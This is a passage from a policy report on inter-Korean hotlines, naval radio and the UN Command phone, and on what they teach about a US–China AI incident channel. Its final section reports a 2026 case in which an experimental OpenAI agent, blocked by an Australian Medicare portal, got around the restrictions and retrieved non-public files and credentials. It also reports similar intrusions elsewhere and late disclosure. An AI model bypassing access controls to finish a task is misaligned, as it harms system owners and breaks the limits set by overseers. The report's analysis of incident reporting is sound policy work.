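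On 21 September, mines in the DMZ wounded three South Korean soldiers. The South's military and the UN Command, the US-led force that signed the armistice, concluded that North Korea had planted the mines deliberately on the southern side of the border. The North called this a fabrication.

A month later, at a press conference on 23 October, South Korea's deputy defence minister, Kim Hong-cheol, proposed military talks. He wanted the two armies to agree where the border runs, discuss restoring the military lines and find ways to prevent accidental clashes. The North had ignored a similar offer in November 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul proposes talks with Pyongyang over disputed MDL, but response unlikely*, but that offer had not included restoring the lines.

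UN Secretary-General António Guterres then urged the two sides to reopen their channels, including the military ones. On 10 November Kim Yo-jong, the North Korean leader's sister, called him "prejudiced and irresponsible" (The Korea Times, *N. Korea rejects UN chief's call for inter-Korean dialogue after mine blast*, 2026).

### Silence as a signal

North Korea still communicates with the South through published statements, but it has stopped using the channels on which the South could ask a question or quietly correct a mistake. Published statements are good for accusing and threatening, and nobody can interrupt them. In *Kim Yo-jong's barrage of words despite vow to act*, Park Won-gon, a professor in Seoul, counted 22 statements published under Kim Yo-jong's name in six months, ten of them aimed at South Korea.

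A government that wants to show displeasure has several reasons to do so by not answering a hotline. It takes almost no effort, since officials only have to ignore the phone and no troops move. It is easy to reverse. On 3 January 2018, Kim Jong Un ordered the Panmunjom line reopened at 3 pm, and his officials called at exactly that time. The two sides spent 20 minutes checking the equipment. The silence is also easy to notice, because the ministries in Seoul usually tell reporters about a missed call the same day.

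Cutting the line hurts the side that values it more, and South Korea has clearly shown that it is that side. After North Korea cut the line in 2016, South Korean officials kept calling from Panmunjom twice a day for more than 18 months, as Newser's *South Korea Calls North Korea Twice a Day* (2017) describes. They sometimes shouted messages across the border through a bullhorn.

This persistence makes it even easier for the North to stay silent. Because someone is always waiting at the southern phone, North Korea can refuse calls for years and still ring on the day it needs to. It could also get a message through when it wanted to during the 2020 cut, as it did that September, when Kim Jong Un sent a notice expressing regret after his navy killed a South Korean official. Seoul could end this advantage only by leaving its phone unattended, which would be foolish because the next call might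 be a warning.

But a government that is bluffing about war can ignore a call as easily as one that means it, so an unanswered call is poor evidence of intentions. This may be one reason why North Korea went on to blow up the liaison office in 2020, which was much harder to reverse. Silence also becomes less informative over time. After three and a half years, South Korea learns nothing new from another missed call and would be far more surprised by an answer.

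### Telling a cut from a fault

Daily calls make a cut obvious quickly. The Korean armies were due to speak at 9 am and 4 pm every day, so a side that stopped answering would miss a call within 17 hours, the longest gap between scheduled calls. With a weekly call like the one between India and Pakistan, the first missed call could take seven days to come.

One missed call is weak evidence that North Korea has cut a line deliberately. In October 2022 the North failed to answer one morning, hours after it had fired a missile over Japan, but it picked up later that day, and Seoul attributed the gap to "technical difficulties", according to NK News' *Hotline glitch?*. In November 2010 a forest fire destroyed the military line near the east coast, according to the South Korean Ministry of National Defense's *2020 Defence White Paper*. Even on the third day of the 2023 silence, a South Korean officer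 said that the military had not ruled out a malfunction (Asia News Network's *Inter-Korean military hotlines go unanswered for three days*).

The best clue to whether a silence is deliberate is how many lines go quiet at once. If each of three lines had an independent 1 in 100 chance of being faulty on a given morning, all three would fail together about once in a million mornings. These figures are invented, and a power cut or a shared cable would make a joint failure much more likely. But if several lines on separate routes miss two calls in a row, the other side is almost certainly staying silent on purpose.

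The same timetable also gives North Korea something to withhold, because it can only refuse calls that Seoul expects. With two liaison calls and two military calls on an ordinary weekday, the North could snub Seoul four times a day, and each announcement to the press made the snub public. Seoul might do better to keep the results of routine calls private for the first few days after the North stops answering, which would let the North resume without appearing to back down. But reporters would ask about the calls, and an opposition party would probably accuse the government of hiding bad news.

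### Why a more useful line makes a better lever

If a line matters more to one government, the other can gain more by cutting it. A simple inequality, which is the author's sketch and not taken from the literature, makes the problem clearer. Let *s* be what South Korea loses when the line is dead and *n* what North Korea loses. Let *k* be the share of its own loss that Seoul would give up in concessions to get the line back. Leaving aside the value of simply expressing anger, North Korea gains from a cut when

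*k* × *s* > *n*.

Suppose the South loses 10 when the line is cut, the North loses 2, and the South would make concessions worth up to half its loss. The North can then expect 5 for giving up 2. Making the line twice as useful to the South alone raises the expected concessions to 10. Making it twice as useful to both sides still leaves the North with a reason to cut it, since it can expect 10 for giving up 4. The line is safe only when the North's loss is large enough compared with the South's, or when the South will concede little or nothing.

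South Korean politicians have argued about whether to make concessions for the sake of the lines. When the lines were restored in July 2021, an opposition spokesman said that two-way communication is dialogue but one-way communication is "courtship", and a smaller party said that the line had become "a hostage to North Korea's demands" (Na, in *Restoration of Inter-Korean Liaison Line*).

The record on concessions is mixed. South Korea's government promised a law against the leaflets before the North cut the lines, and parliament passed the ban in December 2020, but the North kept the lines closed for another seven months. In August 2021 Seoul went ahead with the exercises and the North cut the line again. So either the North was asking for more than Seoul would concede, or it often cuts lines to express anger and isn't bargaining. In the second case, refusing concessions would not protect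 the line.

One way round the dilemma is to keep the channel technical and low in status, so that nobody bothers to cut it. The air traffic lines are the best evidence for this. North Korea left them open in 2016 when it shut every other line through Panmunjom, and they stayed open through the cut of June 2020 too. It cut them in 2010 but reconnected them that October, almost three months before the liaison line. They probably last because they deal only with passing aircraft, which is also why Moon and Boo hardly regard them as communication between the two governments.

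Low status alone is not enough. The Panmunjom line began as a Red Cross telephone between middle-ranking officials but became a symbol of the whole relationship. Publicity may matter more than rank. Moon and Boo list the secret line between the intelligence services as "suspected to be operational" after the 2020 cut, and cutting a line that nobody admits to having would send no public signal.

A second approach is to make both sides need the line, which raises *n*. Air traffic control does this, since a collision would be bad for everyone. The Kaesong complex was a larger attempt, with hundreds of telephone lines serving the South Korean companies there. In September 2013, North Korea restored a military line that the two sides needed for travel to the site. But shared projects can themselves be used as leverage. Seoul closed Kaesong in 2016 to punish a nuclear test, which ended the shared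 need for those lines. The daily exchange about illegal fishing boats should have been useful to both navies, but it didn't stop North Korea from cutting the military lines in 2020. When the two sides repaired those lines in 2018, South Korea had provided the North's equipment under a special exemption from UN sanctions, which suggests that the South needed the lines more than the North did.

The parties can also design messages that require no answer. South Korean officials did this with a bullhorn, and a deputy minister did it at a press conference. Vincent Brooks, who commanded US forces in Korea, told VOA that his side also used a loudspeaker at Panmunjom when the North would not pick up in 2016 and 2017. He considered an acknowledgement much better because it confirms that the message has arrived.

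One-way messages work well for a government that has had an accident and wants to explain it. India could have sent one in March 2022 whether or not anyone in Rawalpindi replied. The drafters of the US–China AI channel could make the first notice complete in itself, so that a receiver who refuses to answer still gets the facts. Refusing to answer would then achieve less. One-way messages can't help the injured side, though, if the government responsible doesn't report the accident.

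*Why closing the inter-Korean hotline should be off the table*, an NK News opinion article on the 2016 cut, argues that neither side should ever use the line this way. A promise not to do so would be worth having, but it probably wouldn't stop a government angry enough to cut a line.

### Did the lines prevent clashes?

Moon Chung-in and Boo Seung-chan conclude that the lines prevented accidental clashes, kept others from escalating and made talks easier to arrange, but that North Korea's "excessive politicization" has made them unreliable. Both know the subject from working in government. Moon advised South Korea's president on security until February 2021, and Boo became a defence ministry spokesman. But their government was trying to reopen the lines, which gave them a reason to view the lines favourably.

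There is strong evidence that the liaison lines help the two Koreas arrange talks. In 2018 the governments used the intelligence line to prepare for a North Korean envoy's visit to Seoul and South Korean envoys' trip to Pyongyang. Without it they would have had to use intermediaries or public statements, which are slower and easier to misread.

The argument that the lines prevent escalation rests mainly on one case. On 29 June 2002 a North Korean patrol boat attacked a South Korean naval vessel near Yeonpyeong Island, and six South Koreans and 13 North Koreans died. The North promptly sent a message, probably over the intelligence line, since the military lines did not open until September. The message said the clash "was not deliberately planned or intended", blamed lower-ranking people at the scene and expressed regret. The fighting did not escalate.

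The story comes from the memoir of Lim Dong-won, the former intelligence chief who had helped set up that line, so it deserves some caution. Even so, it is a good example of a government disowning an attack in time to make a difference. In his account, the line helped limit the clash but did not prevent it.

It is harder to say whether the cuts have caused clashes. The worst violence has often come before a cut. The Panmunjom line was working during the killings of 1976, the submarine landing of 1996 and the sinking of the *Cheonan*, and North Korea cut it days, weeks or months later. North Korea shelled Yeonpyeong Island during a cut in November 2010, killing four people, but the attack was deliberate, and a working telephone would probably not have stopped it. In these cases, the cuts look like a symptom of bad relations rather than a cause of the violence.

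In 2026, a missing liaison line probably does the most harm when accidents happen at the border. North Korean soldiers have been laying mines and building walls there since 2024, and the South's military said in October that they had crossed the border 50 times that year, according to Boston 25 News' *South Korea proposes military talks with North Korea*. Many of the 1,292 border markers from the 1950s have disappeared, and the armies disagree about where the border runs, so some of the crossings may be mistakes. Kim Yo-jong claimed that South Korean troops gave 2,870 warnings and fired 201 warning shots between 1 August and 17 October, or about 37 warnings and two or three shots a day.

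A military line would let one side say in the morning where its work party was going, so that the other could object before the soldiers arrived. At present the South broadcasts a warning or fires a shot once the soldiers are there, and each army has to guess whether the other has made a mistake. A line would not settle the border dispute, and it would not have stopped anyone who planted mines on purpose.

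## Other Korean channels: the leaders' line, ships' radio and the UN Command telephone

When North Korea stops answering the liaison lines, South Korea can in principle try three other routes: a telephone between the two leaders, the radios on the two navies' ships, and the US-led UN Command's telephone at Panmunjom. In September 2020, when only the UN Command's phone was still in regular use, North Korean sailors killed a South Korean official at sea.

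### The leaders' line

The two governments installed the leaders' line on 20 April 2018, a week before President Moon Jae-in met Kim Jong Un at Panmunjom. Officials tested it with a call of 4 minutes and 19 seconds between the Blue House (Moon's office) and the State Affairs Commission in Pyongyang, according to DW's *North and South Korea open historic hotline* (2018). Moon and Kim planned to talk on it before the summit, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported, but the line was still unused on 13 May, according to Park's *Moon, Kim to talk over inter-Korean hotline 'soon'* (2018). An official in Moon's office expected a call "sooner or later".

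No conversation between the two leaders on this line is publicly documented. Boo and Moon (the scholar Moon Chung-in, not the president) write that the line helped to arrange the leaders' second meeting, on 26 May 2018. Staff may have used it for that, but President Moon's memoir makes even this doubtful. He recalls urging Kim at the May meeting to agree to a hotline, which would be an odd request if a hotline had just helped to arrange that meeting. Kim worried about security, suggested email instead and said that he came to the office only once or twice a week, according to a review of the memoir in The Diplomat (2024).

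John Bolton, a former US national security adviser, also wrote that Moon had said Kim never used the line. *John Bolton's Shots at President Moon*, a South Korean newspaper article published in translation by Watching America, repeats the claim. Bolton disliked Moon's diplomacy, but his story fits Moon's own account.

Sources disagree about where the northern telephone was. Park says it was on Kim's desk, South Korean officials say at the State Affairs Commission, and Boo and Moon say at the ruling party's headquarters. Kim was so rarely in the office that an aide would have answered most calls at any of these places. By contrast, the prime ministers of India and Pakistan reportedly talked during the Kargil war.

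Moon and Kim wrote to each other instead, exchanging as many as 38 letters by Moon's count. They were still writing in September 2020, three months after North Korea cut the leaders' line along with the others, and their letters the next spring led to the reopening of the liaison lines. In May 2021 Kim proposed rebuilding the liaison office that his government had blown up. He wrote again in April 2022, just before Moon left office, while North Korea was rapidly increasing its missile tests.

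Letters probably suited Kim because he could choose his words with advisers and did not have to respond on the spot. They were useful for repairing relations, but letters are far too slow for an accident in progress. Their warmth was also weak evidence of Kim's real attitude. Two days after Moon gave a speech to a North Korean audience, Kim wrote to US President Donald Trump that he wanted to discuss denuclearisation without Moon, whose interest he called "unnecessary".

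### Radio between warships

The West Sea, as Koreans call the Yellow Sea, has no border that both countries accept. South Korea enforces the Northern Limit Line (NLL), which dates from after the Korean War, while North Korea declared a different line in 1999. Chinese boats fish illegally in these waters, and both navies chase them. After the deadly clash of June 2002, the two militaries agreed on 4 June 2004 that their ships would talk to each other by radio. KCNA's *Second North-South General-level Military Talks Held* (2004), from North Korea's state news agency, gives the text. A statement by South Korea's government, ROK Ministry of Unification's *Result of the working-level meetings for the inter-korean General-level Military Talk* (2004), adds the practical details:

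- Ships call each other on 156.8 or 156.6 MHz, which are standard marine frequencies, and switch to another frequency if they can't use those.
- If the radio fails, or if engine trouble or bad weather forces one ship close to another, the crews use agreed signal flags and lights.
- The two sides exchange information about illegal fishing boats at least once a day.
- Other business goes over a telephone line on shore.

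On 14 June the navies tested the radios for two hours in five areas near the NLL. The ministry said this was the first successful radio contact between their ships since 1953.

The shore line took longer. The agreement called for a separate line by 15 August 2004, but Boo and Moon date its opening to 13 August 2005. Meanwhile, North Korea had begun boycotting talks, first because Seoul had stopped a group from travelling north to mourn the late leader Kim Il-sung. The North did not answer the telephone when the next military meeting was due on 19 July, according to Pacific Forum's *Mostly Off, Again* (2004).

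Unlike the telephones, ships' radio lets one captain reach another in seconds without going through two capitals. But the frequency is open, so anyone nearby can listen, and a captain can't be sure who is speaking.

### The reply that officers kept from their superiors

On 14 July 2004, a month after the test, a North Korean patrol boat crossed the NLL, apparently in pursuit of Chinese fishing boats. South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff said that their ships had called it four times, received no reply and fired two warning shots at 4:47 pm (The Washington Times, 2004). The boat turned back within minutes. The new radio procedure seemed to have failed because North Korea had ignored the calls.

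North Korea protested that it had answered, and an investigation in Seoul confirmed this. The crew had replied without using the correct code. According to VOA's *South Korea Defense Minister Offers Resignation Over Information Leak* (2004), they also claimed to be a Chinese fishing boat. A later report in The Washington Times said that South Korean naval officers heard this and decided not to report it because they feared their superiors would order them not to fire.

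The ministry reprimanded five officers. The military's intelligence chief, who had leaked the secret radio log to defend the navy, lost his job, and the defence minister offered to resign.

The officers had good reason to be suspicious, because the patrol boat had lied in its reply by calling itself a fishing boat. But their superiors could have judged the lie for themselves, and the officers withheld the reply because it might have changed the order. Kim Jong Wang of the Sejong Institute in Seoul told VOA that the affair reflected a conflict between front-line officers, who wanted to respond promptly, and a president who wanted to lower tension.

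The radios worked that afternoon and a message passed between the two crews, but it did not reach the people who had to decide what it meant. A second office that heard the same radio traffic but did not command the ships might have helped. South Korea could also have told its officers to pass on every reply, including those they thought were false, and to add their doubts.

An AI incident channel could fail in the same way. Suppose Beijing warns Washington about a stray AI agent, but the warning goes only to a US agency that has been secretly watching that agent. The agency may want to keep watching, and may withhold the warning for fear of an order to shut the agent out. Sending the same notice to a second office would prevent the first from quietly withholding it.

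### Later clashes, and two different borders

Confrontations at sea continued despite the radios. On 1 November 2004 three North Korean patrol boats entered waters that the South claims near Yeonpyeong Island and ignored radio warnings. They left 83 minutes after entering, once South Korean ships had fired ten warning rounds, according to the AFP report *S.Korean navy fires warning shots at North's vessels* (DefenceTalk, 2004). In November 2009 the two navies exchanged fire near Daecheong Island after the South had again broadcast warnings.

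One reason is that the two sides disagree about the border. The Washington Times reported that they seemed to be talking about different lines in some of the 2004 radio exchanges. Some South Korean analysts suspected that North Korea was using the radio to undermine the NLL. A radio call can help a captain who has made a navigation error, but it does little if he believes he is in his own waters or has orders to act as if he were.

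According to South Korea's Ministry of National Defense, the two Koreas promised in their 2018 military agreement to "fully restore" the 2004 arrangements, wording that implies the arrangements had lapsed. By February 2020 the navies were in radio contact every day at 9 am, The Asia Business Daily reported in *Ministry of National Defense*. North Korea stopped answering that June.

### The pink phone

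The UN Command's bright pink telephone to the North Korean army dates from a June 1998 agreement on talks between generals from the two sides. Its northern end is in Panmungak, the same building as the northern end of the liaison line. Duty officers check the line twice a day. Yang's *Pink North Korea Direct Hotline Released by UN Command* reports that the command said in early 2020 that the two sides had exchanged 130 notifications as of the previous year. In another year the command passed 86 messages to the North, The Statesman reported. That is about one message every four days, with more than eight line checks per message.

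Much of the business concerns practical matters, such as returning the remains of soldiers from the Korean War, clearing mines and coordinating helicopter flights. We Are The Mighty, an American military website, describes a US Navy officer named McShane, whose North Korean counterparts know that he has a Korean girlfriend and likes the Los Angeles Dodgers. On days when there is no message, they call to tell him so.

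North Korea also stopped using this line for a long period, starting in March 2013, when it declared the armistice void in protest at US–South Korean exercises. Vincent Brooks, a former commander of the UN Command, has described how its officers later resorted to a bullhorn at the border. The World Economic Forum's *This is how North and South Korea communicate with each other* (2018) reports that, by some accounts, bullhorns were the most frequent means of communication between the two Koreas in those years.

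Shouting is possible at Panmunjom because Panmungak stands only 80 metres from the border. The speaker cannot be sure that anyone wrote the message down, and shouting is useless for anything confidential. North Korea restored the telephone in July 2018, after Kim had met both Moon and Trump.

The UN Command telephone stayed open when North Korea cut its lines to Seoul in 2020, and apparently again after April 2023. In October 2024 the North Korean army announced that, to prevent a misunderstanding, it had sent the US military a telephone message about its plans to close off and fortify the border. That December the UN Command still described contact at set times twice a day (Trembath 2024, *The United Nations Command-Korean People's Army Hotline*).

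There is little public evidence of the phone's use in 2025 and 2026. In July, the Korea Times (2026) still described the phone at Panmungak as a direct hotline, though it reported that North Korea had put screens around the building in April, apparently for renovation. The command has had many matters to raise with North Korea, since it judges whether work at the border breaks the armistice. According to DW, it told reporters that North Korea is allowed to lay mines on its own side of the line but that any mine south of it is "an automatic violation".

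### The killing of September 2020

Lee Dae-jun, a 47-year-old official of South Korea's fisheries ministry, disappeared from a government ship near the NLL on 21 September 2020. North Korean sailors found him in the water the next day and shot him about six hours later.

The timetable below combines the findings of South Korea's state auditors, as given in The Asia Business Daily's *Moon Administration Neglected 'North Korea-Drifting West Sea Official' Despite Awareness*, with Yang's account from the time, *What Did the Military Do During the 9 Hours Before the Missing*. The auditors reported in December 2023, under Moon's conservative successor, and their wider accusations of a cover-up are politically contested. The timetable is mainly meant to show when officials knew and when they sent a message.

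| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 September, about 11:30 am | Lee's crewmates notice that he is missing |
| 22 September, 3:30 pm | A North Korean boat finds him, 27 km from where he disappeared |
| 5:18 pm | The Joint Chiefs tell the president's National Security Office |
| About 6 pm | South Korea's intelligence service tells a director at the Unification Ministry, who does not tell the minister |
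| About 7:30 pm | The national security adviser and his deputy go home |
| 8:50 pm | The North Koreans, who had lost Lee, find him again |
| 9:40 pm | They shoot him, and later burn what the South's military judges to be his body |
| About 11 pm | The military tells the defence minister and the Blue House |
| 23 September, 4:45 pm | South Korea sends a message through the UN Command, asking about the missing man |

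The message went out 19 hours after Lee's death, and there was no reply by the next day. The Unification Ministry then said it had no way to contact the North, according to The Korea Times' *Unification ministry says 'no communication channel to contact North Korea'* (2020). That was true of the ministry's own lines, which North Korea had cut in June along with the military lines and the leaders' line. North Korea was also not answering the ships' radio.

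Boo and Moon argue that a working military line in the West Sea could have prevented the killing. This is possible, but South Korea made no known use of the route it did have during the 4 hours and 22 minutes between the report to the National Security Office and the shooting. Officials seem to have assumed that the North would rescue Lee. The auditors found that the head of the crisis centre thought he would only need to write a report closing the case. A military official told reporters that nobody had expected a shooting. The Japan Times (2022) reported that lawmakers thought the delay in telling other ministries might have contributed to Lee's death.

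The intelligence services' secret line may also still have been working, and South Korea's service knew about Lee by 6 pm. It is unclear whether anyone tried the line.

### What a message might have changed

North Korean sailors probably knew who Lee was, since South Korea's defence ministry said he had told them he was a government official. The most useful thing Seoul could have added was that it knew where he was and wanted him back, because it is easier to kill a man at sea if you think nobody knows you have him.

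The sailors' behaviour also suggests that they did not at first intend to kill Lee. According to *DPRK’s Capture and Summary Execution of Mr. Lee Dae-Jun for COVID-19 Prevention*, an account by TJWG, a human rights group in Seoul, they had him hold a rope for three hours until he let go from exhaustion, then spent two hours finding him again. The South's military believes that North Korea's naval command gave the order to fire just before the shooting. A message could therefore have arrived before the decision was made.

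But North Korea may have been under standing orders to shoot intruders to keep out Covid-19. The message would also have had to travel from Panmunjom to Pyongyang and on to the naval command in little more than four hours. Sending it would probably still have improved Lee's chances, though nobody can say by how much.

Seoul had one understandable reason to hesitate. Asking about a man in a particular patch of sea would have revealed that it was following events through intercepted North Korean communications. But on Monday, before the North had found him, South Korea could have sent a message that revealed no secrets: "One of our officials is missing at sea near Soyeonpyeong Island. If you find him, please keep him safe and tell us." The military could have sent it through the UN Command and also read it out over the ships' radio, where it needed no reply.

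South Korea did something similar the next month. After a fishing boat strayed across the NLL and came back, the military announced over the marine radio network that the boat had crossed because of a navigation error and had returned. The Asia Business Daily's *Military and police released hands until fishing boats crossed the NLL* reports that the North made no unusual movements. The North might have made none anyway, but the notice took little effort and removed one reason for alarm.

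North Korea has sent useful notices even when relations were bad. During its boycott of talks in August 2004, its liaison officer at Panmunjom gave the South a day's warning before a dam released water towards it. On 25 September, after Lee's death, the United Front Department, the party agency that handles relations with the South, sent Kim's apology and the North's version of events, as WVTF (2020) reported. The department is at the other end of the intelligence line, so the apology may well have come that way. Two days later South Korea asked the North to reopen the military line to discuss a joint investigation. The line was still dead the next morning, according to Inquirer's *N. Korea unresponsive to S. Korea's call for reopening military hotline* (2020).

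### A second route in someone else's hands

The UN Command's pink phone is valuable mainly because it often works when Seoul's lines don't. Between September 2000 and mid-November 2026, the liaison line was dead for about 101 months in total, and the pink phone was dead for only about 26 of those. North Korea's army therefore had an open line to the UN Command for roughly three-quarters of the time when the North would not answer the South's officials. These figures are this report's own calculations from the dates of the cuts, and they assume that the phone has stayed open since 2018.

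North Korea probably keeps the phone open because it wants a line to the Americans. The phone also lets it take messages from an American officer while publicly refusing to talk to the South Korean government. To help in an emergency, an intermediary needs its own regular contact with the side receiving the messages, as McShane had. A country that offers to pass on messages only after a crisis begins would first have to find the right person.

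The UN Command is not neutral, however. An American general leads it, and in July 2004 North Korea asked the United Nations to dissolve it. The 2013 cut followed from a quarrel with Washington as well as Seoul. The command also blamed North Korea for the September 2026 mine blast, so the officers who carry messages to the North belong to an organisation that accuses it. A holder with no stake in the dispute would avoid this problem, but North Korea might have less reason to answer its calls.

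An intermediary also adds a delay, since the sender has to brief someone else before the message can go. The pink phone and the liaison line end in the same building, so a fire or power failure there could disable both. In 2020, officials who knew that Lee was in danger did not ask the UN Command to call until he was dead. A written rule could have required duty staff to try the UN Command within, say, fifteen minutes whenever a South Korean was in danger in the North and Seoul's own lines were down. They would not have had to guess first whether the North meant to rescue him.

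## An AI agent in an Australian government portal: a late notification in 2026

On 24 September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an AI agent from the US company OpenAI had hacked a government website in June. The site was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers look up spending under Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

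Australia is a close ally of the United States, and OpenAI hopes to expand there, so hostility can't explain the delay. The case shows how slowly news of an AI incident can travel even between parties on good terms. The United States and China would face the same obstacles as well as distrust.

The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI used only internally and without the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked it to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the restrictions and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI and the government both said they had found no sign that it accessed anyone's medical records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare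 web portal* reported that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

### Ninety-three days

In November the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Most of the dates below come from a timeline based on them in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* is the source for the report to the cyber security centre, and WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) is the source for the technical briefing.

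| Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent enters the portal (still 18 June in the United States) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, and the agency tells the Australian Cyber Security Centre |
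| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive apologises to a parliamentary inquiry |

The news reached the prime minister's office 93 days after 18 June. For up to 55 of those days, OpenAI did not know. It then knew for at least 29 days before telling the Australian government, which took another nine days to pass the message up to its own leaders.

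OpenAI attributed its part of the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The delay resembles the Indian defence ministry's two-day silence after its missile accident in 2022, and the extra time did not produce an accurate account in either case. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. But in a longer account published on 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company said the model had retrieved credentials, among other things, as IT-Online reported.

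The email went to an address where the public can report security problems. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry in October that staff were "thinking about this as a technical situation" and had wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Emailing technical staff is the normal way to report a flaw in somebody else's website, but OpenAI was also reporting that its own agent had used the flaw to get in, and that news needed to go to someone else.

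The agency handled the message much like any other tip-off. Its staff checked that inbox once a day, and it attracted hoaxes, as Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, admitted. They found the email after a day and a half, and after the weekend they spent Monday and Tuesday confirming that the weakness was real. Services Australia also has a security centre that works around the clock, so analysts were on duty when the email arrived at 2:42 am, but OpenAI had not sent it to them. They joined in on the Monday night.

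On 16 September, while Services Australia was still working out what had happened, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of which mentioned the breach. Tom's Hardware explains that OpenAI puts cases affecting outsiders on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. There is good reason to delay publication, since revealing a weakness before its owner has fixed it helps other intruders, but that doesn't justify a delay in telling the owner privately. For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew about a hole in a government server and the government did not, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

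Australian officials also worried about publicity. In the tabled messages, government staff asked whether OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The two sides on an AI incident channel could have the same problem, and the receiver may have to draft a press release before it does anything else about a breach. It would help to agree in advance on how long the receiver has before the sender goes public.

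### What OpenAI changed

Kwon flew to Sydney for the hearing on 6 October. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He said OpenAI had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", and would now notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly.

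Some evidence suggests that notification had already become faster. Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm if they use the internet in a way they shouldn't. The week before the hearing, this had allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. That is only one case, reported while the Australian parliament and press were watching closely, but it suggests that most of the delay in August and September was avoidable.

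### How this differs from a missile accident

Pakistan tracked the Indian missile on radar, but the Australian government did not detect the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that Kwon agreed with a suggestion at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Albanese ordered an inquiry into why government systems had missed it.

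OpenAI did not know what its agent had done either until it searched old records, which it did only because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Information Age reported that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search, using around 7,000 specialised chips to have its AI models read about 50 petabytes of data.

A deadline of three days from discovery never takes effect if a company doesn't look for incidents, and it leaves the companies that search hardest with the most to report. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts without finding a similar case in Australia. A smaller laboratory might not be able to afford such a search, or might prefer not to make one. Any duty to report therefore has to come with a duty to keep and check records of what agents do.

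The people who first knew about the missile worked for the Indian state, whereas those who first knew about the portal worked for a private company, and it is unclear whether OpenAI had told the US government anything by the time it wrote to Canberra. If the agent had entered a Chinese ministry instead, American officials might not have known there was anything to report on the channel. If Beijing had found the intrusion and asked about it, they might have denied it in good faith. Chinese investigators would have seen an unexplained intruder retrieving internal files from a government server, and they would probably have suspected espionage after tracing it to an American company. The American denial would then have made the later explanation harder to believe.

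A missile also lands in one place, while an AI incident can affect many. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents of this kind. Its agents had also got into US government sites, including that of the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing*. Albanese said there were dozens of other cases, which he had not known about when he announced Australia's. A hotline between two capitals covers only part of such a problem. The same review can turn up victims in several countries, and any that hears about it from the news will want to know why another got a private call first.

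News of an intrusion also stays useful for longer than a call about the missile, which would have lost most of its value within hours. It is useful while the vulnerability remains open or the agent might return, which in Australia was months, so a notice that arrives after three days could still provide most of the benefit. If the agent is still active or is damaging something, the deadline should again be minutes or hours.

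### A duty, a deadline and an office

Before the US government can tell the Chinese government about an accident at a laboratory, it needs a law that requires developers to report accidents by a deadline, and an office that can receive the reports and pass them on. Several governments have set up parts of such a system, though mostly for events more serious than the Medicare breach.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition roughly covers death or injury caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and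 a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Nobody was hurt in June, and neither OpenAI nor the Australian government has described any deception of that kind, so the breach probably was not a critical safety incident under the Act.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows California's law in many respects but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. If either rule had applied to this breach and the deadline had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August in California and by 15 August in New York. It wrote to Australia on 10 September. Reports under both laws go to state offices, so the federal government, which would run the channel with Beijing, would need a dependable way of getting them.

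The European Union's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". It defines a serious incident by its result, such as a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The accompanying voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of between two and 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. A few internal files from a statistics server would probably not count as a serious incident.

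China has the shortest deadlines. Its 2025 cybersecurity incident reporting measures give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident, and most other network operators four hours. But the measures apply mainly to organisations whose own networks were affected. They don't clearly cover a Chinese laboratory whose agent has broken into a server abroad, and they can't help when the victim hasn't noticed the intrusion.

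Australia had no general duty of this kind. Before the breach, Services Australia had acknowledged in its own plans that it had no legal power to make outside companies share information about breaches involving its credentials, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The government is now considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome. Anthropic's head of safeguards said his company would already tell the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". Albanese has promised national AI laws early in 2027 (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*).

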